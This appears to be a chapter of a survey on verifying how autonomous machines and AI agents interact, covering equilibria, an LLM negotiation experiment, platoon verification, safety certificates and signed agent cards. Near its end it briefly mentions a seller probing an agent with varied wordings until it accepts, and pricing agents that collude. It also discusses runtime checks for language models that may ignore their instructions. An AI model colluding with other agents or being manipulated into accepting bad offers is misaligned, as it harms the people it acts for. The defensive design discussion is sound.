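The undecidability proof needs a coalition of two whose members see different things, such as two of an owner's vehicles that have to act together while each sees a different road. Alur and colleagues prove that the problem of what a single machine can enforce is decidable for games in which the players take turns, though it can take exponential time.

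Even then, the problem is decidable if each agent's memory has a fixed limit. *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (Vester, 2013) shows that it is undecidable for three or more agents if their memory is finite but has no fixed limit. *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) allows unlimited memory and proves decidability for cases such as hierarchical observation, in which the agents can be ranked so that each sees everything that those below it see.

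### What happens if everyone acts in their own interest

Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues (2016) argue in *Rational Verification* that checking every run overlooks how the goals of agents with different owners affect their behaviour. Some runs are possible but will never happen, because no agent would choose its part in them. Other behaviour makes sense only given the agents' goals. Bidders on eBay, for example, wait until the last moment because auctions there have a fixed deadline.

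Rational verification checks a requirement only on runs that result from rational choices. Choices usually count as rational if they form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each agent, such that no agent could do better by changing only its own. *Rational Verification*, a survey by Abate, Gutierrez and colleagues, distinguishes two problems. E-Nash is whether the requirement holds in some equilibrium, and A-Nash is whether it holds in all of them.

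Suppose that each vehicle's only goal at the junction is to get across. Then both get across in every equilibrium, even though this requirement fails on some runs and the van can't enforce it. If a pair of strategies leaves the van stuck or crashed, it is not an equilibrium, because the van could do better by changing its own strategy. If the vehicles crash, the van could instead wait one round and follow. If both wait for ever, it could go. If the taxi has crossed and the van is still waiting, the van could go too. The same argument applies to the taxi.

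This result has three limits. First, it covers only strategies that don't involve chance. Suppose a vehicle gets 1 point for crossing first, 0 for crossing second and −1,000 for a crash, and loses nothing by waiting. Then there is also an equilibrium in which each vehicle goes with a probability of 1/1,001 in each round, and one meeting in 2,001 ends in a crash. Changing the payoffs can remove this danger. If the van has right of way and the taxi would be fined 2 points for going first, the taxi would lose 1 point overall by going first, so it does better to wait. No equilibrium then includes a crash, even among strategies that involve chance.

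The makers also have to design their vehicles for the same equilibrium. Without the fine, there is one equilibrium in which the van goes first and another in which the taxi does. If the van's maker assumes the first and the taxi's maker assumes the second, both vehicles go at once and crash. Each vehicle's action is the best reply to what its maker expected the other to do, but the two actions together aren't an equilibrium, so checking all equilibria doesn't detect the crash.

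Some games have no equilibrium, so any requirement holds trivially in "every equilibrium" of those games. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2026) avoids this by checking the requirement against responses that are as rational as possible, meaning that no agent could gain more than a very small amount by changing its strategy.

Brice also studies stricter kinds of equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium can rest on an empty threat, such as a seller's threat to destroy goods rather than lower the price. Subgame-perfect equilibria rule this out by requiring the strategies to be an equilibrium after every possible history. The definition of a Nash equilibrium also covers only one agent changing its strategy at a time, so it can miss what a group could do. For protocols between agents that don't trust each other, Brice proposes an equilibrium in which no group can harm an outsider without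 also harming one of its own members. *Pareto-Rational Verification* (2022) instead treats everything around a self-driving car at a crossroads, including two other cars and the traffic lights, as one party with several objectives. The car has to get across safely whenever that party achieves a set of objectives and couldn't have achieved another as well.

This takes a lot of computation. In a basic model in which each agent sets its own true-or-false variables in every round, Abate and colleagues report that both E-Nash and A-Nash are 2EXPTIME-complete. Restricting the agents' goals can make the problems easier. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (2022) shows that E-Nash is only PSPACE-complete if each agent maximises its average reward. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) presents EVE, a tool that solves both problems for agents whose goals are temporal logic formulas.

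### Whether machines are rational

Rational verification is only useful if real counterparties come close to being rational. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports that self-driving agents in simulated scenarios were not consistently rational. The term is broader here than in game theory. For example, a rational car that copes with a critical situation also copes with an easier one, such as the same situation with larger gaps between vehicles. Many testers rely on this assumption when they choose test cases.

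For AI agents, the most direct test is *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (August 2026). Two agents had to divide two goods, with 100 units of each. One agent valued the first good at 2 points per unit and the second at 1, and the other agent had the opposite values. Each agent knew only its own values. Together they could earn a maximum of 400 points if each took all of the good it preferred, but an equal split of both goods would earn only 300, or 75% of the maximum.

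The agents negotiated under three conditions: in free conversation, under a formal protocol of offers and replies, and under the same protocol with a program that checked each message before delivering it. If a message broke a firm rule, for example by changing the deadline, the program returned it to its sender with an error. If an offer was valid but worse for its sender than the previous one, the program delivered it with a note. There were 30 trials per condition with each of two small language models, both much less capable than the best current models.

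| Model | Condition | Trials with agreement | Average share of maximum, where they agreed | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Protocol | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Protocol and checks | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Protocol | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 |
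| Llama 4 Scout | Protocol and checks | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 |

The protocol raised the rate of agreement by less than the table shows. The researchers read the three conversations with Llama 3.1 that had been counted as failures and found that two had ended in agreements their software had missed, so the true rate was about 97%. In most conditions the agents did little better than an equal split, although both would have gained by trading.

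The checks made little difference to the average result. They mainly made results more consistent, and that effect is clear only for Llama 3.1. For Llama 4 Scout, chance could easily produce the drop from 6.6 to 5.8 in 30 trials. The study lists the program's intervention rate among its measures but doesn't report it, so how often the agents broke the rules is unknown. The program also can't detect manipulation in words that break no rule, and the researchers did not measure how much time or computation the program added.

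A second experiment used a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. In such an auction, bidding one's true value is the best strategy whatever the others do. The item was worth 90, 65 and 40 points to the three bidders. In all 60 auctions it went to the agent that valued it most, as the theory predicts. Llama 4 Scout always won with a bid of exactly 90, but Llama 3.1 did so in only one of 30 auctions, and its winning bids ranged from 75 to 100.

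Someone who checked only who won would have missed this difference. The bid of 75 did no harm because the next bidder valued the item at only 65, but it would have lost to an honest rival with a value of 80. An owner who replaces the model behind an agent may therefore change how it bids without breaking any rule of the auction. The evidence is limited, though. Both models came from the same family, and each negotiated only with copies of itself. A third experiment, in which three agents tried to divide up tasks, had a faulty design and produced one agreement in 24 attempts.

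### Assuming the worst or assuming self-interest

Assuming the worst has the advantage of requiring no knowledge of the counterparty's goals. Any guarantee the van can enforce this way holds even if the taxi is broken, hacked or badly programmed, as long as the model includes every move the taxi can make. The drawback is lost cooperation, because a van that must never risk a crash can never go first, and two such vans will wait forever.

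*Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) takes the opposite view, that a system is usually meant to be correct only when the agents around it pursue their own objectives. More designs count as correct under this standard. For example, a van with right of way can go at once if the fine will deter the taxi. But if the taxi is late for an airport run, crossing first might be worth 5 points to its owner instead of 1, and the taxi would gain 3 points by going first even after the fine. If both vehicles then go, they crash because the engineers misjudged the taxi's goals. An equilibrium can also be undesirable when the goals are estimated correctly, since sellers' agents that collude on prices may be acting rationally.

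Engineers can use different assumptions for different requirements. They can settle on a program for the van, then check that the van never crashes whatever the taxi does and that it gets across if the taxi responds rationally. A van that always waits for the taxi to cross passes both checks. It can't cause a crash, and a taxi that knows the van will wait does best by going first, after which the van can follow. The drawback is that the van always crosses second, and other owners can take advantage of this.

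The second check also assumes that the taxi can predict what the van will do, either from experience or, as some researchers propose, by inspecting the van's program. A taxi that runs the same cautious program as the van doesn't make this prediction, so both vehicles wait and neither ever gets across.

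## Deciding whether to interact

Autonomous systems can often choose whether to interact, although the van at the junction has to deal with the taxi. A tractor can refuse to work with a baler, accept it only at low speed, or stop halfway through the field, and an AI agent can turn down an offer. When engineers know little about the other system, this choice may be the part of the interaction they can verify best, because it happens inside their own machine.

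### Correct decisions and fortunate ones

Engineers can verify that a machine decides correctly based on the evidence it has at the time, but the outcome also depends on whether that evidence is true and complete. Suppose a tractor must have evidence that a baler never brakes hard before accepting it. If the tractor accepts a baler without that evidence, the decision is incorrect, even if the baler turns out to have gentle brakes and nothing goes wrong. The tractor decides correctly when it accepts a baler with a valid braking certificate, though a hidden crack could still make the baler's brakes seize and tip the tractor over.

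A machine commits a wrongful acceptance if it interacts when its evidence does not meet its conditions, and a wrongful refusal if it declines when the evidence does meet them. A machine that refuses everything never commits a wrongful acceptance, so engineers need a requirement against each error. The first is "never start unless the conditions are met", and the second is "if the conditions stay met, start by a set deadline".

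Refusing can also be dangerous. *Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) describes an Airbus A300 whose software reset the cockpit displays in 1997 because it classified the reported roll rate, more than 40 degrees per second, as implausible. The reading was real, and the reset left the pilots without instruments while they were trying to recover from a major upset. The rule itself needed validation, since the software had followed it and checking the software against it would have found nothing wrong.

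How strict the rule should be depends on how much a successful interaction earns and how much an accident costs. If baling a field earns $200 and an accident costs $200,000, accepting the job pays only if the probability of an accident is below 200/200,200, or about 1 in 1,000. The legal limit may be much lower, particularly when an accident would harm bystanders. Limiting the interaction changes both amounts, since a slower baler earns less per hour but does less damage in an accident.

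### Checking the decision program

To tell whether a decision was correct, engineers need to know what information the program had and which rule it applied. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) make both explicit by writing the decision-making part of a system in terms of beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is a statement the program stores as true, such as "there is an obstacle ahead", though it may be false. A goal is something the program has to achieve. A plan is a rule that selects actions, such as "if the goal is to reach the shed and the path is clear, follow the path". Other software turns sensor readings into beliefs and carries out the chosen actions.

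The requirement then changes from G ¬bad, "nothing bad ever happens", to G B ¬bad, "the program always believes that nothing bad is happening". Dennis and colleagues argue that it is most important to establish that the program never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. This matches the definition of a correct decision and leaves the real effects of the choice to a separate analysis.

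A program model checker runs the actual program, not a model of it, through every combination of beliefs it might receive. Dennis gives a small example in a later paper, also called *Verifying Autonomous Systems*. A robot has one plan to stop if it believes there is an obstacle, and another to follow a path if it believes there is one. Each belief may be present or absent, which makes four cases. If the path-following plan has priority, the robot drives on when it detects both a path and an obstacle, and the checker finds this case. Dennis reports that the method typically finds errors of this kind, where the programmer has not decided what the program should do when several things happen at once.

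Each additional belief doubles the number of combinations. Dennis's second example is a cruise control with four beliefs: that it is safe to accelerate, that the car has reached its speed limit, that the driver is braking, and that the driver is accelerating. The checker has to consider 16 combinations every time the car acts. Checking one requirement took 32 minutes and covered 4,906 states. Assuming that drivers never press both pedals at once, and that they accelerate only when it is safe, reduced this to 8 minutes and 1,677 states.

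The shorter check is valid only while drivers behave as assumed, so the researchers generated a runtime monitor from the same description. They then removed the part of the program that overrides a driver who accelerates dangerously. The altered program still passed the shorter check but failed the full one. In a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at any time, the monitor detected that the assumption was false.

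The full check is useful to a machine that chooses its counterparties. It covers every message a counterparty might send, including false and contradictory ones, as long as each message reaches the program as one of the beliefs in the check.

### Joining a platoon

A platoon is a line of vehicles on a motorway in which a professional driver steers the first and the others follow automatically. Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, verified the program that decides when a vehicle takes each step in joining or leaving. Joining works as follows:

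1. The vehicle asks the leader for a particular place.
2. If the place is at the rear, the leader agrees provided that the platoon is running normally and has not reached its maximum length. If the place is further forward, the leader first has the vehicle behind it open a gap of about 17 metres.
3. Once the leader has agreed, the joining vehicle's driver changes lane by hand.
4. The vehicle switches on automatic speed control and closes up.
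5. Less than 20 metres from the vehicle in front, it switches on automatic steering and notifies the leader.
6. The leader has the gap reduced to about 5 metres and confirms that the vehicle has joined.

To leave, a vehicle requests permission from the leader, opens a gap, returns control of speed and steering to its driver, changes lane and notifies the leader.

Most of the properties that Kamali and colleagues report for the program guard against wrongful acceptance. For example, a vehicle that wants to join never starts to change lane if it never believes that the leader has agreed, and never switches on automatic steering if it never believes it is close enough. A vehicle that never joined any platoon would also satisfy these properties. Kamali and colleagues therefore also verified that a vehicle eventually starts to change lane if its requests lead to an agreement.

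Checking the first property rules out a lane change before the vehicle receives permission, although the property may look too weak because it seems to allow permission to come later. The program has no way to determine in advance whether a message will arrive, and the checker also explores the case in which it never does. An early lane change would violate the property in that case.

Checking the program took around 12 hours. The checker could not handle a whole platoon or measure time, so Kamali and colleagues built a second model that reduces each vehicle's program to the messages it exchanges and the actions it takes, and adds clocks. It contains a leader and three other vehicles. In this model, changing lane takes 15 to 25 seconds, and opening or closing a gap takes 5 to 15 seconds. Uppaal, a model checker for systems with clocks, completed each check in less than 3 seconds. It verified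 that whenever a vehicle has received an agreement, the gap is already open.

It also found that joining takes 50 to 90 seconds. But the steps that Kamali and colleagues list add up to only 30 to 70 seconds, so either the model contains other delays or one of the figures is wrong.

A theorem combines the two sets of results. The check of the program lets messages arrive at any time, which includes every timing that could occur in reality, so its results still hold once clocks are added. The timing model can leave out the program's reasoning because this takes almost no time. Together, the results show that no vehicle starts to join until the platoon has made room for it. This conclusion rests on several assumptions:

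- A vehicle believes that the leader has agreed only if the leader really has. A forged message would make this false.
- The timing model matches the program. Kamali and colleagues built it by hand, then expressed its behaviour as requirements and checked these on the program.
- Vehicles always open gaps and close up in time, although they may be too slow to change lane, and the leader deals with one request at a time.
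- The steering and speed controls work. Other engineering methods have to establish this.

The study covers the decision to stay in a platoon less fully. It omits the procedures for late radio messages, which keep the platoon together if the delay is temporary and dissolve it if not. When Kamali and colleagues added these procedures, the program became too large for the checker to verify any property. The results therefore cover a vehicle that leaves with permission, but not one that has lost contact with the leader. The plans also start from a goal of joining, so they determine how a vehicle joins a platoon, but not whether that platoon is a good one to join.

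A follow-up by Kamali, Linker and Fisher (2018), *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time*, adds reasoning about space. A vehicle claims part of a lane before moving into it, and reserves the space it needs to operate safely.

### Certificates that machines evaluate when they meet

The platoon's vehicles can rely on a simple "agreed" because the same team designed all their programs. Machines from different makers need to find out what the others can guarantee and under what conditions.

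Experts normally certify a system only once it is complete, which is impossible if the system comes into being when two machines meet. Rushby (2007), in *Just-in-Time Certification*, called for new approaches to certification, and a year later proposed leaving part of the work until the system is running. Experts would first set out their safety argument in the form

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

which means that if assumptions A₁ to Aₙ hold, then it follows that system S meets requirement R. They would establish this in advance. Monitors would then check during operation those assumptions that a machine can check.

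Some assumptions are about the machine's own condition. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues use "self-certification" to mean checking whether a system is still within the bounds for which a regulator certified it. The system compares a model of its own parts with a model of what its safety depends on. For example, if a sensor should report 20 times a second but reports only 10 times, the system can conclude that the sensor is faulty and stop relying on it. A sensor that reports on time but gives wrong values is harder to detect. The system can detect that its certificate may no longer apply, but it does not issue itself a new one. Detecting this is a reason to limit an interaction or leave it.

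Schneider (2014), in *Conditional safety certification for open adaptive systems*, extended runtime certification to machines that meet, building on work with Mario Trapp. A conditional safety certificate is an assume-guarantee contract that a machine can evaluate. It has four parts:

- Guarantees are the safety properties that the machine can offer, usually at several levels.
- Demands are the safety properties it needs from other machines.
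- Runtime evidence consists of facts to establish during operation, such as whether a sensor works.
- For each guarantee, a Boolean function, built from "and" and "or", determines from the demands and the runtime evidence whether the guarantee holds.

Evaluation starts with the leaves, the machines that demand nothing from others. They check their runtime evidence and pass on their guarantees. Each machine that depends on them then works out which of its demands are met and which guarantees it can offer. The last machine, the root, is responsible for the joint task. If several of its guarantees hold, it uses the best.

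In *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities* (2020), Reich, Schneider and colleagues designed such certificates for a platoon of two trucks. The rear truck uses the RSS formula, which depends on the front truck's speed, to calculate its gap. It can offer its best guarantee, a short gap, if radio messages take less than 300 milliseconds, its own speed measurement works, and the front truck guarantees that the speed it reports is at most 2 km/h too high.

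The front truck can guarantee this if it can measure its speed from both its wheels and its engine. If the wheel measurement fails, it can guarantee its reported speed only to within 4 km/h, and the rear truck drops to its middle level, with a longer gap. The difference in the gap can be small. In the earlier example of two cars at 108 km/h, the safe distance was 79 metres. It becomes about 81 metres if the front car's reported speed may be 2 km/h too high, and about 83 metres if it may be 4 km/h too high. Without certificates, the rear vehicle would always have to assume the larger error.

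If the radio becomes too slow, the rear truck can no longer guarantee safe platooning at all, but it cannot leave at once. In the timing model of Kamali and colleagues, opening a gap takes at least 5 seconds. So before a truck accepts a short gap, it needs a guarantee that it can leave the platoon safely even if the conditions for platooning fail while it is following that closely.

*Overture*, a guide to these certificates from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, separates two checks. The first, made when machines form a group, tests whether their certificates could ever be compatible. The second runs continuously and tests whether the conditions currently hold. Each machine takes a majority vote over its most recent readings so that it doesn't react to a single bad one. With three readings, one false alarm has no effect, but a real failure must appear twice before the guarantee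 changes. Using more readings would reduce wrongful refusals, but the machine would rely on a failed condition for longer.

### A tractor and a baler

In the earlier example of a baler that controls another maker's tractor, the industry could agree that the baler's maker is responsible for the safety of the two machines together. The baler would then be the root, and the maker's engineers would begin by listing what could go wrong. One hazard listed in *WP6*, a document from the European research project EMC2, is that the baler's rear gate opens when it must not, for example because a sensor has failed or another device has made an unwarranted request. Another hazard is that the tractor starts moving by itself from a standstill.

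A standard for farm machinery grades how reliable the protection against such a hazard must be. Near homes, people may be close to the machines for 1% to 10% of the working time, so protection against unexpected movement must reach level d. Further away, where the figure is 0.1% to 1%, the less strict level c is enough. The baler's certificate can therefore offer three guarantees, from best to worst:

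1. Full automation anywhere.
2. Full automation, but only away from homes.
3. Restricted automation, in which the baler neither steers the tractor nor sets it moving from a standstill.

Let D mean that the tractor guarantees protection at level d, C that it guarantees at least level c, and A that the satellite position and a map place the field away from homes. D and C are demands, and A is runtime evidence. Leaving out all other hazards, the Boolean functions are:

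- guarantee 1 = D
- guarantee 2 = C and A
- guarantee 3 = true, so it always holds

The tractor is the leaf. Suppose that it guarantees level d when both of its speed sensors work, level c when only one works, and nothing when neither does. The result at the root is then:

| Working speed sensors | Tractor's guarantee | Near homes | Away from homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Level d | Full automation | Full automation |
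| One | Level c | Restricted automation | Full automation |
| None | None | Restricted automation | Restricted automation |

If one sensor fails, demand D is no longer met. This doesn't affect the work away from homes, but near a village the farmer has to steer. A certificate without conditions would have to be based on the assumption that people are always nearby, which would wrongly rule out full automation for many tractors. Adding conditions, however, makes safety depend on the map. If the map omits a new playground, the baler will choose full automation with too little protection, even though its decision is correct given the evidence it has.

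Products on sale use simpler certificates. Kubota offers a tractor that any implement certified by the industry body AEF can control, so Kubota no longer has to approve each pairing of tractor and implement. Manitoba Co-operator's *Massey Ferguson balers now tell tractors how fast to go* reports that another maker is fitting such controls at the factory in 2026 because farmers have trouble finding skilled operators.

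These tractors still have an operator. According to John Deere's guide to one baling system, the tractor stops when a bale is ready and speeds up again only after the baler has ejected the bale and the operator has started the tractor moving. The example also relies on an operator, who connects the machines, selects the task, reads the result on a screen and starts the work. Without an operator, several things would have to change.

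The machines would need their own evidence that nobody is in the way. Fraunhofer IESE describes a factory robot that uses a laser scanner and is designed for people approaching at up to 1.6 metres per second. A baler that needed 2 seconds to detect someone and stop would have to keep at least 3.2 metres clear on every side, plus a margin for the scanner's errors. The machines would also need sensors for anything a person now confirms by hand, such as whether the baler is properly attached. In Fraunhofer IESE's example, the runtime evidence includes a health and safety engineer's approval of the installation.

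The third guarantee would change most. It always holds because a person can steer and set the tractor moving. Without that person, a tractor at the lowest level, restricted automation, would have to stand still. If a sensor failed near homes, the machines would be stranded in the field until somebody came. To avoid this, an owner would need a fourth guarantee, for example that the machines can drive slowly to the edge of the field, and evidence that doing so is safe with one sensor.

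### Where certificates fall short

Certificates work only if the machines describe safety in the same terms. In Fraunhofer IESE's method, a guarantee meets a demand only if both refer to the same type of service and their values fit. A guarantee of "at most 2 km/h too high" meets a demand for "at most 4 km/h too high". But if the baler demands a maximum stopping distance and the tractor guarantees a minimum braking force, the check fails, even if an engineer could calculate one from the other. Fraunhofer IESE expects standards bodies to define the shared terms, but until they do, machines will refuse to work with many others that are safe.

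The method also arranges machines in a graph without loops, so if two machines' guarantees depend on each other, there is no leaf at which evaluation could start. The rule that lets each guarantee rely only on earlier steps can prove some of these pairs safe, but the engineers would have to complete the proof in advance and build the result into the certificates.

Certificates do not cover hazards that nobody foresaw. Rushby describes an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in 2005, when two engines stopped for lack of fuel although other tanks held plenty. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps. They compared their health, giving too little weight to the ability to send commands, and the healthier one took control. Both had known faults that the rules permitted in flight, but the fault in the one that took control prevented it from sending commands. The backup systems did not start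 because the computers had not both reported failure. The aircraft landed safely in Amsterdam.

Some hazards are known but hard to check for. In another of Rushby's cases, a Boeing 777 near Perth made a series of wild movements in 2005 because its autopilot was acting on almost random data. The software that produced the data assumed that at most one accelerometer was faulty, but two had failed. Rushby notes that it would not have been feasible to monitor this assumption directly, because a machine cannot always identify which of its parts are faulty. A certificate could have listed the assumption as runtime evidence, but the machine could not have reliably confirmed it.

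Machines that meet in motion also have little time to decide. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h is 100 metres from a crossroads when it starts communicating with another car. If it brakes at 4 m/s², it needs about 24 metres to stop, so it has about five and a half seconds to exchange certificates, gather evidence and decide before it can no longer refuse by stopping short of the crossroads. Evaluating the Boolean functions takes a tiny part of this time, but messages may be late and the evidence may need several readings. The car therefore needs a default for when time runs out, and engineers have to verify that the default is safe even if the other car never answers.

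### When a neural network decides

AI agents have more time for checks than cars do, since an agent buying shoes can usually wait a minute. But a program model checker needs explicit beliefs and plans, and a neural network has none that a checker could list.

Engineers can instead take the final decision away from the network. The language model searches for offers and proposes one, and a small conventional program accepts it only if certain conditions hold. A checker can verify this program while assuming that the model might propose anything, much as Dennis and colleagues treat sensors. Two of the 2026 designs described earlier, the one in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* and the layered checks of Bensalem and colleagues, work similarly. Writing the conditions into the model's instructions gives much weaker assurance, because a model may not follow them, as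 in Jin's tutoring experiment.

Suppose that the small program lets an agent buy shoes only if they cost at most $100 and the buyer can return them within 14 days. The program can read the price directly, because it is a number in the order, but the right to return the shoes may be described in a page of text. If a language model reads the page and reports "returns accepted", the proof covers only what the program believes, and any wrongful acceptance will come from the model's reading. The platoon has the same gap between belief and fact, since a vehicle must not believe that the leader has agreed unless it has, but ordinary language makes the gap much wider.

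The model can narrow this gap by attaching evidence that the program can check, such as a reference to standard return terms that the seller has signed. Checking an answer is often far simpler than finding one. The model may compare a thousand sellers by methods nobody understands, but the program only has to confirm a few facts about the seller the model proposes. If that seller uses its own wording, the program has to refuse or ask a person, so requiring stricter evidence leads to more wrongful refusals.

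A program that can only block a model's proposals cannot make the model find a good one. Engineers testing such an agent therefore need to count the good offers it fails to accept as well as the bad ones it accepts.

Conditional certificates could supply evidence in the right form, but they depend on experts who know what might go wrong. Such knowledge is realistic for narrow dealings such as payment or delivery, where an industry could agree on the terms. For an instruction such as "get me the best deal", nobody has a complete list of hazards to base the requirements on.

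Where no explicit rule is possible, testers have to distinguish correct decisions from lucky ones. They can present the same offer many times with and without a key piece of evidence, such as the return terms. If the agent accepts equally often either way, its decision does not depend on that evidence, even if its explanation sounds good and its purchases have turned out well.

Testing can also establish an upper limit on how often an agent wrongly accepts an offer. If the agent makes no wrongful acceptances in n independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n, so showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without an error. Testers have to start again whenever the model is updated, and the agent should treat any untested version as outside its certified bounds. The limit also applies only to offers like those in the test, whereas a dishonest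 seller can try different wordings until the agent accepts one and will then use that wording every time.

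## Whether another system's claims can be believed

A tractor that accepts a baler because of the baler's safety certificate relies on that certificate being true. The tractor could require evidence on four points: who is responsible for the baler, what software the baler runs, what that software does, and which goals the baler will pursue once the machines are connected. Evidence on one point does not settle the next. For example, a reputable maker can ship a faulty software version, and a well-known version can still do something unexpected.

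| Point | Evidence | Who produces it | Who checks it | What still rests on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who the counterparty is | Signed description or credential | Its owner, or a body that vouches for it | The other machine | That the signer told the truth |
| What software it runs | Attestation | A chip in the counterparty | The other machine | The chip's maker, and that nobody has extracted the chip's key |
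| What that software does | Proof sent with the program | The developer | The other machine | That this program is the one running, and that the proof covers the right requirement |
| What it intends | Public commitment | The counterparty | Anyone who can see the messages and the outcome | That it will keep its word |

Researchers met the problem of intentions early, when they tried to define what a message from one program to another means.

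### Messages defined by beliefs

In the 1990s, several groups designed common languages for software agents from different developers. Each message had a type, such as "inform" or "request", and some standards defined these types by what the sender believed and intended. France Télécom's language, Arcol, took this approach, and the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) based its own standard on it. In Arcol, an agent could inform another of a fact only if it believed the fact and had established that the other agent did not. Two agents that had just agreed on a price of $5 could not confirm the deal by repeating the price, because each knew that the other already believed it. Arcol also required agents to be sincere, so it was of little use for negotiating with unfamiliar agents.

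Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, called the semantics of such a language verifiable if an independent observer could determine whether an agent conforms to it. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, explained why FIPA's definitions fail this test. Checking that a program follows the rule "inform only what you believe" requires attributing beliefs to it, and nobody knew how to do that for beliefs of FIPA's kind. Looking for a list called "beliefs" in the code doesn't help, because most programs have none, and two programs with the same list can behave differently.

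Wooldridge's solution was to replace belief with a kind of knowledge that engineers can calculate. Let g and g′ be joint states of the whole system, and write g ~ᵢ g′ if agent i's own memory and its position in its program are the same in both. Then:

agent i knows φ in state g if φ is true in every state g′ with g ~ᵢ g′

An agent may send "inform φ" only if it knows that φ is true, and may ask whether φ is true only if it does not already know.

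Suppose a baler reports "the gate is shut" whenever its sensor reads 1. If the sensor never fails, the gate is shut in every state with that reading, so the baler knows it is shut and the report follows the rule. If the sensor can stick at 1, the gate is open in some state that looks the same to the baler. The baler then never knows that the gate is shut, and all its reports break the rule, even the true ones. Engineers can avoid this by assuming that the sensor works, but then the tractor relies on that assumption too.

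Checking conformity is now ordinary program verification, but it requires the sender's program and a model of its environment. A company has both for its own agents but seldom for anyone else's.

### Public commitments

In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh proposed defining a message by what it publicly commits the sender to. He pointed out that raising a hand at an auction counts as a bid whatever the bidder intended, and that pressing "submit" in an online shop authorises a charge. The promises between Alice and the bookseller in the earlier example are such commitments.

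Under Singh's definitions, an agent that informs another of something is committed to its being true, to believing it, and to having reason to know it. An agent that makes a promise is committed to the promised event happening, to intending it, and to being able to bring it about. A request usually commits the receiver only if the receiver accepts it, unless the receiver took on the duty earlier, for example by joining a marketplace whose sellers must answer every request for a price.

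An observer with a record of the messages can work out what each system has committed to do for the others, and can detect a broken commitment by comparing it with what happened. Makers don't have to reveal any code, so they can keep their trade secrets.

An observer cannot verify everything, however. Singh includes a commitment to sincerity, but accepts that agents in open systems cannot safely determine whether another agent is sincere. An observer can at most catch an agent contradicting itself. Singh also defines a promise to mean that something will eventually happen, so the parties have to add a deadline before an observer can prove a breach. The observer must also be able to see the outcome. A tractor can measure how hard a baler brakes, but if an agent promises not to share a customer's address and then shares it privately, the customer's record of messages looks the same as if the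 agent had kept its promise.

Singh notes that commitments can be broken, though further commitments may prescribe what the offender then owes. These apply only after the breach, when a tractor may already have tipped over. The prospect of a penalty may deter a counterparty from lying, but only if the victim can find out who is responsible.

### Signed cards and credentials

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google launched in 2025, lets AI agents from different developers find and instruct each other. Each agent publishes an "agent card". According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, a card must contain the agent's name, description, version, capabilities and skills, and the addresses where others can reach it, but a signature is optional.

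The Agentic AI Foundation describes how signing works in version 1.0 of the protocol:

1. The owner's software puts the card into a standard form, with the entries in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces, so that the same card always produces the same text.
2. It signs this text with the owner's private key. The signature names the matching public key and gives the address of a list that contains it.
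3. The client puts the card it received into the same standard form, fetches the public key and checks the signature. If anyone has altered an entry since the owner signed the card, the check fails.

A fraudster can still copy a well-known seller's card, replace the seller's address, sign the result with a new key and link to a list that contains that key. The signature will be valid, so the client will detect the fraud only if it also checks that the key belongs to the seller. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* therefore argues that clients need a trust policy that specifies whose signatures they accept, where they get the keys, and what happens when somebody revokes a key or a card. The protocol leaves this policy to whoever runs the client.

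With a good policy, a client can use the signature to establish who published the card and that nobody has changed it. The signature is not evidence that the agent has the skills listed on the card, or that the program answering at the address is the one the card describes, but it does make the owner accountable. If a baler brakes hard despite a promise of gentle braking on its signed card, the tractor's owner can prove who made the promise.

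A credential backs a system's claim with a third party's signed statement. For example, the farm machinery body AEF could sign a statement that a certain baler passed its tests. *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, would let A2A agents show only part of a credential, so a baler could prove that it passed a braking test without revealing who owns it. In the underlying technique, the issuer combines each fact about the agent with a random number, computes a hash of the result (a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes), and signs the list of hashes. The agent then reveals only the facts it chooses, with their random numbers, and the client checks that their hashes are on the signed list. The agent also signs a message with its own key to show that it has not copied somebody else's credential.

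The tractor must still rely on the issuer's tests, and the baler may have received new software since. Someone must also be able to vouch for the other system. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents under one organisation, agents whose owners have agreed on common rules, and agents in open environments with no central authority. An organisation can issue credentials to its own agents, and a group with common rules can agree on an issuer. Two agents in an open environment may have no issuer that both accept. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the gaps in the infrastructure needed for safe interaction.

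### Evidence of what software is running

Attestation gets its evidence from a chip in the counterparty's machine. ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, the thesis for a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, defines it as proof that genuine hardware has loaded specified software. A typical exchange has four steps:

1. The chip's maker puts a secret key in the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
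2. When the machine loads a program, the chip computes a hash of it.
3. The other machine sends a random number. The chip signs this number together with the hash, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
4. The other machine checks the signature against the maker's certificate, and the hash against its list of acceptable programs.

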